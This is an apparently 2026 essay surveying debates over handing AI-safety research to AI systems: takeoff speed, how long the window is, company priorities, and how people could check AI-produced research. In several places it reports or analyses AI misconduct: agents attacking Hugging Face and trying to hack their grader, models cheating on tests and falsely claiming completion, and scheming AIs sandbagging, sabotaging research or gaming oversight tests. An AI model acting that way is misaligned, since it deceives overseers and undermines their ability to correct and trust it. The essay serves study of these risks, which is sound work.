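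He also expects it to need little hardware. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run, and even train, an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. Researchers with ten or so data-centre chips could train one in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build one, so a group could take its time only if it was far ahead and kept its methods secret. Even then, he thinks caution would add months, not years.

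If this is right, the new systems can't help with their own alignment. Byrnes argues that once such an AI is good enough to contribute to alignment research, it can easily invent superintelligence, because that takes only a bit more tinkering, whereas alignment takes hard conceptual work. Language models could still help, and he supports using them, but they would have access to the new system for two years at most.

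They might have longer than that to prepare, however. In 2025 Byrnes estimated that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. If language models become transformative some years before it arrives, successors can spend those years on theory. Byrnes thinks early preparation is possible, because if the new paradigm is going to resemble the brain, researchers can study brains now. But successors couldn't test anything on the real system, and they wouldn't know how long they had. So his view leaves very little time for experiments but perhaps a fair amount for conceptual work, where he expects language models to help least.

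### The case for a slower takeoff

Byrnes presents most of these numbers as guesses. Greenblatt disputes them in a comment under the essay. He expects weak versions of any new paradigm to come before strong ones, and people to make up for the early versions' inefficiency with enormous amounts of computing power. He thinks somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Making the method efficient would be the slow part, because an early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts.

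He doesn't accept that if intelligence has a simple core, researchers will find it quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers still needed many years to work it out. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

The computing needed to go from skilled to strongly superhuman performance depends heavily on how much skill each increase in computing adds. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase raised the Go skill of AlphaZero-style programs by roughly two to four standard deviations, measured against the spread of skill among human players. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it, so going from one to the other takes something like 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard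 deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the whole range, it would take $10^{5.5/1.2}$, or nearly 40,000 times as much. A machine that reached the skilled level in two weeks would then have to run for about 1,500 years, unless it was replaced with a bigger one or the method improved.

Byrnes replies that his claim covers only the period after the new system starts doing things that language models can't do. He compares language models to the older Go programs, which played quite well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison, which Byrnes calls imperfect, awkwardly implies that language models will automate a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm arrives, and that the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best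 people. That would favor both Usefulness and Timing.

Another commenter argues that the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, because natural selection works in small steps that each have to be useful. Researchers who had found half of these innovations might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person, and they would still have a lot of work to do. Someone else objects that researchers copying a brain needn't find the pieces in the order that evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

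Another reader doubted that the gaming chip would have enough memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many of those synapses an AI would need to imitate.

A takeoff over several years seems more likely than one over a few weeks, mainly because earlier AI methods worked badly for a long time before they worked well. But that isn't enough to justify stopping safety research now. Anyone who gives Byrnes's fast takeoff even a 20% chance should give Timing at most 80% in cases where the danger comes from a new paradigm, unless they think language models could do nearly all the work before that paradigm appears.

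### How soon a new paradigm could come

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that people are wrong to take comfort in the idea that dangerous AI needs a new paradigm, because this need not delay it by decades. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* years more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so he expects an advance of that size in about 16 years.

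He also gives a 25% chance that the wait is no more than three years for the smaller advance and five for the larger. A common way of writing the law gives nearly the same numbers:

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

This is 50% when $t = a$ and 75% when $t = a/3$. So there is a one-in-four chance that the wait is shorter than a third of the time that has already passed. That third is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning.

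Companies could then put the new method to use faster than they did the transformer. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computing power now. Alexander expects laboratories to ignore new paradigms for as long as scaling up language models works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing alternatives, after which progress will continue from where language models left off.

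A commenter under Byrnes's essay gives a separate reason not to count on a long wait for human-level AI. In 2025, a training run using about as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000. By 2030 it should cost about $30,000, so many more people will be able to try new ideas at that scale. The commenter thinks that such reasons shouldn't by themselves lead anyone to put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

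None of this is good evidence for a particular date. Lindy's law uses only the age of the last advance, so the estimate depends on which advance you pick. If you count from chain-of-thought reasoning, which Alexander lists under 2024, the expected wait is only two years. Still, his argument makes it hard to be confident that the wait will be long.

Switching paradigms would also cause trouble for delegation even without sudden jumps. If laboratories switch when language models stop improving, successors won't get a long quiet period in which language models are at their best and nothing more dangerous is on the way. And if language models stop improving before they become transformative, laboratories will move on before the promised help arrives.

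### What a window is worth

The speedup formula given earlier can quantify these arguments. Suppose making dangerous agents safe would take ten years at today's pace, and each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people wouldn't shorten it. The ten-year figure and the shares and speeds in this table are illustrative.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed on that share | Speed of the whole field | Progress in two years | Progress in six months |
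|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.6 years' worth | 0.9 years' worth |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 7.1 years' worth | 1.8 years' worth |
| 95% | 50 times | 14.5 times | 29 years' worth | 7.2 years' worth |

Successors could finish ten years' worth of safety research in two years only if AI did 95% of the work at 50 times human speed, and even then they couldn't finish it in six months. People would still need six months to do the other 5%, so a six-month window would be just long enough if AI did everything else instantly. Once AI is fast, having it do a larger share of the work saves much more time than making it even faster.

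The same arithmetic bears on Redundancy. If AI does 80% of ten years' work at ten times the speed, its share takes nearly ten months. Only people can do the other two years of work, so the total exceeds a two-year window by nearly ten months. Today's researchers could close the gap by doing ten months of the human-only work in advance. To save successors the same amount of time by doing work that AI could do, they would have to finish all eight years of it.

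Redundancy may be nearly true of the safety work that AI will soon do well, such as running large numbers of known tests, and quite false of the rest. If today's researchers expect to hand their work over to AI, they should focus on the tasks that AI will take over last. Nobody knows exactly which tasks those are, but forming new concepts and persuading people are reasonable guesses.

### Why later researchers could be worse placed

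The usual argument for Redundancy is that later researchers will know so much more than we do that our efforts will hardly matter. Byrnes answers it in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023). Endgame safety is his name for safety work left until the last moments before AI could get irreversibly out of control, or even until afterwards. He agrees that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can work out what a bug in a line of code would do until somebody has written the line. He also agrees that endgame researchers will know more about how the AI works and will probably have early versions to test. But he thinks they will be much worse placed in other ways.

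The developers will be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy the AI soon, someone less careful probably will. Extra people won't help much, because some work can't be sped up by dividing it. Conceptual research seems especially likely to take years, and a counterintuitive idea may take years more to win broad agreement, because people have to refine the arguments, gather evidence and work out how to teach it. With evolution and plate tectonics, agreement seems to have come only after the last opponents died. If safety depends on complicated tools, engineers also need time to design, build and debug them. A field that hires very quickly ends up with people who know less about the subject or need long training.

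Some options will also be gone by the time the help arrives. An early hint about safety can steer researchers towards a safer kind of AI, but once one approach is widely known and nearly finished, no other is likely to catch up. Delaying deployment is already hard, and it will be harder when powerful actors all over the world think they could finish with a short burst of effort.

Byrnes also warns that researchers can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. Faced with a deceptive system, they may apply a patch that only makes it better at avoiding detection. Or they may discover too late that the only real fix is to start again with a new approach. His last reason for working now is that the endgame may already have begun, because nobody can be sure that important insights are still missing.

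Byrnes mostly had human successors in mind, and AI helpers would remove some of these problems. Copying a trained model is far quicker than hiring and training a person, and AI that is good at programming could build tools quickly. It might also speed up conceptual research, if it can do such research. But it can't do much about reckless competitors, or about officials and executives who need years to change their minds. These last two problems remain even if Usefulness is completely true, so defenders of delegation can't answer them by pointing to better models.

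Some people instead want the endgame to start sooner, so that the important work can begin. Byrnes compares this to making every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then resume work, which is plainly worse than letting them work in the meantime. Others argue more carefully that an early endgame would go better because less spare computing power would be available to drive a sudden takeoff. Byrnes thinks this argument relies on guessing the order in which bottlenecks will come.

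A commenter defended an early start on different grounds. If three companies have the best models and one of them, Anthropic, concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to safety. If everyone waits two years and five more companies catch up without caring much about safety, the share might be an eighth. This is at least a reason to consider who has the models as well as how good they are. But an early start would waste time if the models can't yet do useful alignment research, and the commenter says the argument assumes, among other things, that they can.

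Byrnes accepts a modest version of the case for waiting, in which some safety work can and should happen now, other work has to wait for the endgame, and people should plan for both. A commenter who agreed with him added that safety research needs some progress in AI, because if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment researchers would eventually have been unable to make further progress.

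### Who would get the new capacity

Even if there is plenty of time, the people who control the models have to want safety research. Byrnes complains that capable humans mostly choose not to work on the safety of RL agents, and says that maybe a thousand times more money and effort goes into making these agents powerful than into making them safe. He sees no reason why this would change when language models do the research.

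The factor of a thousand is a guess, but Byrnes describes the neglect behind it in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The reward function is the small piece of code that scores how well an RL agent is doing. Reversing it would make an agent that would have become superhuman at winning Reversi superhuman at losing instead. Even so, he says, a 300-page RL textbook probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. Similarly, neuroscientists interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards, but almost none study what the brain treats as rewarding. Byrnes found the treatment of the question brief and flawed in proposals by LeCun and by David Silver and Rich Sutton, prominent researchers who expect AI to move towards such agents. He still gives them credit for having a proposal, since most of the field doesn't.

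Textbook pages don't measure spending, and Byrnes is describing a kind of agent that few safety researchers work on, so the gap for language models is probably smaller. Researchers also partly choose their own topics, whereas a language model mostly works on what its owner gives it. A single determined funder could therefore get a great deal of neglected work done if it could compete with the AI companies to buy enough computing power.

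Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that AI companies would put most of their human-level AIs to work on alignment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to have AI help align more capable AI. But Dickens points out that AI companies already employ many people, and only a small percentage of them do alignment research. He argues that if it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it should make sense to put most of the staff on it today. The companies answer that they have to advance capabilities to stay competitive. Dickens expects the first company with human-level AI to be only a few months ahead of the next, so it will be able to give the same answer then.

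Companies could reply that today's AI is far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when it gets close. This is possible, but Dickens would find it easier to believe if they put safety first now. An outsider can't distinguish a company that will switch at the right moment from one that never will, because the two behave alike until then.

One commenter thought that companies might not need to switch. If a company keeps devoting 5% of its resources to alignment, that 5% would produce far more research as its AI improves, so alignment might keep up with capabilities. Alignment might even advance faster if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more than alignment research.

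Safety research may need to do more than keep pace with capabilities research. Suppose dangerous agents are six years away at today's pace and safety research needs ten. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the agents arrive in about seven months, and safety research has done six years' worth of work by then, the same amount it would have done without AI. AI helps successors get closer to finishing in time only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if companies devote a larger share of their research to safety.

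OpenAI once promised a larger share, when it pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The pledge didn't cover later purchases, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI used ten times as much computing over the next four years as it had secured by then, the pledge, even if fully met, would have amounted to 2% of that computing.

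OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to getting the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. This is only one case, but it is especially relevant because the team was created to carry out the plan that the delegation argument relies on.

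Companies' more recent statements are hard to compare with that pledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. He gives no number, so readers can't tell whether safety's share is rising or falling, and the fraction includes public communication as well as research.

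### Attempts to lengthen the window

If successors are likely to run out of time, another option is to slow down the research that limits how long they have. Amodei proposed this in the same essay, published in September 2026, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack into the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

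Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but at a pace that leaves them time to make each one safe. He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

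He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment. In the earlier illustration, whether the extra time is enough depends on how much of the work AI does. If AI does 80% of it at ten times the speed, a third year raises the total from 7.1 years' worth of safety research to 10.7, which is enough to finish. If AI does only half, two extra years bring the total to 7.3, still too little to finish.

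Amodei also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This gives some support to people who said then that safety research should wait for better models. But he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, so his argument supports doing the research now.

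Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to lengthen the window, because a system can do damage without being on sale, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

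Governments were much less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States, as the Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). These restrictions make sense if the aim is to give American companies room to be careful, but they make an agreement with China harder to get.

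Whether companies should set the pace at all is also in question. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think people should entrust so much power to Amodei, even if they believe his concern is genuine. His criticism bears directly on Allocation, because the companies that would have to give up revenue for safety are now raising money on the promise of that revenue.

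In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of development, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

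Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of this but doubts that it will bind anyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that the laboratories have given evaluators only part of the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little, and he asks what would happen to a company that did badly in an audit. He also writes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. Without that explanation, the promise to stop does little to extend the window for safety research.

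These measures could give successors more time if the danger comes from bigger language models, because only a few companies can build those and governments can find their data centres. They would do much less to delay a new paradigm that somebody could develop on ten chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that the new paradigm will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and that no government is likely to regulate them. Campaigns against language models may even help these researchers, who can say that they don't like language models either. One of Byrnes's readers expects limits on computing power to push laboratories to look for more efficient methods. If so, a slowdown would give successors more time to deal with language models but less time to prepare for whatever replaces them.

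## Whether people could check safety research done by AI

Extra time helps successors only if they can tell whether the research their AI systems produce is any good. Leike hoped that judging an alignment idea would often be easier than coming up with one. If he is right, people can supervise AI systems that are better at research than they are.

### What an AI researcher would have to do

Joseph Carlsmith examines this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He adopts Leike's idea of a minimal viable product and defines an "alignment MVP" as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Like Leike, he thinks people might be able to build one even if they can't build an aligned superintelligence, since an alignment MVP is no harder.

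People could stay involved by letting AI researchers proceed without waiting for approval, reading the work as it came out, and stepping in only when they saw a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer do anything that matters for the safety or quality of the research.

He also lists ways this could fail. Developers might get an alignment MVP and still not solve the problem, perhaps because no amount of expert-level research is enough, or because they run out of time or give the work too little computing power, staff and attention. Or they might never get one because the AI isn't good enough, though he doubts this would last, since an AI able to escape human control should also be able to do alignment research as well as a top expert. So he expects somebody to have suitable AI before any loss of control, and he concentrates on why they might not get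 good research out of it.

The AI might be scheming, and sabotage its research or deliberately hold back its best work (sandbagging). Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples of good work to train on and too few experts to give feedback. Developers may not bother with the tedious engineering that each new use of AI requires. Or they may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, which is what most of the essay is about. An AI trained by unreliable judges can learn to exploit their biases or to cheat outright, and sometimes the judges don't know how to interpret a result at all.

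### Judging the work and judging where it came from

You can check a string theory textbook by trying to follow the equations, or by asking who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real judgments mix them. A detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that this suspect could invent such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence, because a superintelligence could invent it.

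Carlsmith points out that people trust a human colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is mostly trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI. This weakens what otherwise looks like a strong argument: if humans could ever solve alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, including when an AI writes it. Human researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard "top human expert" refers to.

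AI can help people judge AI, an approach that researchers call scalable oversight. An AI can split a hard evaluation into smaller ones, or two AIs can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Developers can also train a model to imitate careful human judgments, then use it far more often than they could ask the humans. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary gig workers could evaluate new string theory in any of these ways. But an alignment MVP only has to match top experts, and top experts can be the judges, so the gap in expertise between the judges and the AI is much smaller.

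When people can't judge an AI's output, they have to judge the AI itself. They can look inside the model for signs of deception, or study how its behaviour carries over from easier cases. If they can mark physics problems of level one and two but not three, they can train the AI on level one and see whether it does well on level two, which is some evidence about level three. A scheming AI could defeat this test by working honestly on level two to be trusted with level three, so the test depends on ruling out scheming first.

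AI companies will do some of this work for their own reasons, since flattery and cheating also get in the way of automating capabilities research or drug discovery. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring. A mistake in capabilities research wastes a training run, but people might never get the chance to correct a mistake in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Companies might also solve the problem late, using much more powerful AI that is more likely to scheme. And some alignment research may be unusually hard to check.

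### Starting with what experiments can settle

Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it. Checking is easiest when the aim is to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, somebody has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but scientists can test their interpretations on new data, and mathematicians can check each other's proofs. He calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Relativity took enormous insight but isn't conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

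Much alignment research is ordinary science. For instance, researchers found that penalising a model for writing down an intention to cheat hides the intention but doesn't stop the cheating. Anyone with a suitable model can repeat that experiment. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter every part of what they study and run experiments at computer speed. But some of the work is conceptual, such as deciding which threats to worry about, working out what makes a system an agent, and combining many results into a safety case. People go on disagreeing about questions like these for a very long time.

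So he proposes automating the empirical research first and using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Researchers could give two AIs a question with a known answer, have one argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and see which forms of debate lead a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to arrive at those results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people can spot them with AI help. They could also build a simulated society and practise forecasting what it will do.

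This order makes sense and isn't circular, just as building an AI that can do physics wouldn't require much new physics. The last step is the weak point. Experiments can show which oversight methods work on questions with known answers, but whether the same methods work on questions that nobody can settle is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith grants that even the safety case for the first alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do that part without much help from AI.

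Scheming would make all of this harder. Scientists are used to catching colleagues' mistakes, but they have rarely had to review work by people who were trying to make the whole field fail. Carlsmith thought in April 2025 that the models of the time were probably not scheming, and that the first AI able to do expert alignment research might not be either. If it were, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, they could use research from a scheming AI kept under strict controls, but only if they could check the work thoroughly without trusting its source, which again favours empirical research. He also takes seriously the worry that talk of passing the problem to AI will make people forget how much work humans still have to do.

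### Research that looks right

Honest AI could also produce bad alignment research. AI control research aims to keep AI systems from causing disasters even if they are scheming. John Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that this work mostly prepares for the wrong disaster.

In the story he considers most likely, a company builds an AI of roughly human level and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's alignment team has only worked on weaker systems, so it doesn't notice the error, and nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence. The company builds it anyway, relying on the wrong answer. He compares this to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real baby peacocks look nothing like that, but someone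 who has never seen one can't tell from the picture.

Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because arguments that convince a particular team of researchers are much easier to find than a solution. A tool that shows the AI isn't scheming doesn't help either, since a sincere answer can still be wrong. Wentworth adds that the problem remains even if progress to superintelligence takes many steps. Each generation of AI then has to solve alignment for the next, and people have to get the first generation to start a chain of correct solutions.

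Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, replied that this was a reasonable account of the limits of his approach but a poor reason to neglect it. He thinks stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research deserves a substantial share of safety work. Eight months later Wentworth wrote that the two had found that they disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, and that neither had really argued the point. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) finds the slop story plausible and suggests that it brings the interests of capabilities research and alignment research closer together. Paying customers don't want slop either, although they will mostly complain about slop they can recognise.

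### Agent N and Agent N+1

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, develop this worry into a detailed argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1, and then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 99% of the agents rated 99% likely to be safe really are safe. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1 and put it to work on Agent N+2, with humans doing a smaller share of the work each time. Because Agent N+1 will do this research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge it.

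Leaving safety research to AI agents could fail because the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers would know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that developers could end up confident and wrong even if the agents aren't scheming and the research keeps coming.

Their reason is that alignment research is full of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The lack of a clear standard causes trouble only when judgment is also poor. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily. They are much worse at judging what a piece of research implies. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until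 an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 exposed the mistake. In alignment, the decisive experiment would be to put a possibly dangerous AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it does any.

Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and small models made misaligned on purpose. Somebody then has to judge how much these reveal about Agent N+1. Agents also make judgment calls in work that looks routine. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the result. So reviewers may miss choices that affect even the empirical research Carlsmith wants to automate first, although they can rerun the experiments.

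Human research contains mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find an AI's mistakes harder to spot. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would hardly think of. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up on faint clues about who wrote a text, so similar leaks could happen in places no reviewer would check. Later, the best arguments for an alignment method might use concepts that humans can't follow at all.

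The volume of research would also pressure reviewers to read quickly. Once agents begin to invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

Today's models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They don't compare how often reviewers miss AI mistakes and human ones, so the claim that AI mistakes are harder to spot rests on argument rather than measurement. AI could also improve reviewing, because an AI reviewer can rerun every experiment in a paper, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. Tests of automated alignment researchers may eventually show which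 effect is larger.

### Adding up evidence that isn't independent

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is right within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how language models behave. An error in that theory would undermine the evidence from all ten.

To see how much this matters, suppose the developers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a schemer had only one chance in 1,024 of doing so, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test.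 The odds that the agent is scheming are then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(0.9\times\frac{1}{1024}+0.1\right)\approx 0.025$$

which is a probability of about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another hundred tests based on the same theory would hardly lower it. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who treats dependent tests as independent will be overconfident in this way.

The same thing happens with reviewers. If ten reviewers each miss a fatal flaw 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they all miss it once in ten billion cases. But if all ten share a blind spot that hides the flaw in 2% of cases, they all miss it at least 2% of the time, however many similar reviewers are added. Adding a mediocre reviewer without the blind spot would help much more. If that reviewer independently missed half of all flaws, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1%. This is a reason to keep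 people among the reviewers even after AI has become better at reviewing than they are, provided that people and AI really do have different blind spots.

Copies of one model share their weights, training data and reward signals. Human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Several papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. Developers could simplify matters by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent picks those papers, developers have to trust its choice.

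Errors also build up over generations. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that five assessments are all right is $0.95^5$, or about 77%, and for ten it is about 60%. To be 95% sure of all five, the developers would need each one to be right about 99% of the time. If the same methods either work at every stage or fail at every stage, all five are right 95% of the time. But later agents will probably be harder to assess, so developers shouldn't count on the 95% to hold.

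### Training agents to do what people can't check

Researchers in most fields can safely be wrong a few times, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't, so agents will have to do these hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. Training agents directly on approval won't achieve that, because human approval has become unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, to get an agent that can design experiments to test whether a model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent would learn what those tests measure, and if they don't measure honesty, its experiments won't either. Researchers can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task, so they would need either a better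 way to judge it or a theory that predicts how skills carry over.

Some people hope that reinforcement learning on enough checkable tasks will give models good judgment in general, and they cite how well models already write as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing, so developers could train for it directly. Skill at writing is therefore little evidence that models will do well at tasks that people judge badly.

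Scalable oversight would improve the judging. But if you break an assessment into small questions, some of them still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about Agent N+1. This is still an improvement if the small questions are easier than the large one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods can't combine them. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, which works only if settling each step settles the whole claim. Bowkis and colleagues think Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to map such dependencies, may help.

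Their other suggestions are mostly projects that people could start now. Researchers could give non-experts problems that experts have already solved, and measure which kinds of help from AI lead them to the right answer. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. An agent could also summarise a large literature in a few new papers, so that people have only those to read instead of thousands. Researchers could score the new papers by how well another agent, reading only them, predicts the findings in the rest of the literature. If successors have to invent these methods after AI has begun producing most of the research, unchecked work will accumulate while they do so.

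### When people could stop checking

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says his goal is to put himself out of a job. He wants humans to focus on safely "passing the buck" to AI. He defines this as happening when AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. A company could reach this point without announcing it. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a researcher can keep approving the work but can't know what is in it.

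Clymer compares handing a task to AI agents with keeping humans in charge, which is also dangerous because people leak secrets and make mistakes. He thinks handing the task over is safer if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the task involves.

Developers could test AI agents' capability much as employers do. They could question the agents, work with them for several months, and see how often people still improve on their suggestions. To test agents on longer projects, developers could remove a year or two of AI safety research from the training data and ask the agents to rediscover it. This is a good test but expensive, because developers would have to train a model specially. It also shows only whether agents can reach results that people already recognise as good, so agents could pass it and still be bad at judging a kind of argument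 that no human has learned to judge.

Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish. He calls agents trustworthy if they are as safe during the task as they were in tests. He argues that agents that behave well in tests will usually behave well in similar situations, unless they are faking it. So developers have to rule out faking and make the tests resemble the task. But the task might amount to years of human work, far longer than any practical test. He suggests that the agents could keep testing one another as the work grows more complex. If each change is small, they might correct it before the next one. He says he doesn't know whether alignment behaves like this.

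The agents also must not all go wrong in the same way. If they are all copies of one model, they could share a blind spot in their values too, and a single persuasive piece of philosophy could change the values of every agent, leaving none to object. Clymer proposes extra protection in case the agents are less trustworthy than they seem. Developers could have agents watch one another in an arrangement that fails only if several misbehave at almost the same time, or reward agents for reporting one another. He would much rather rely on alignment than on either of these.

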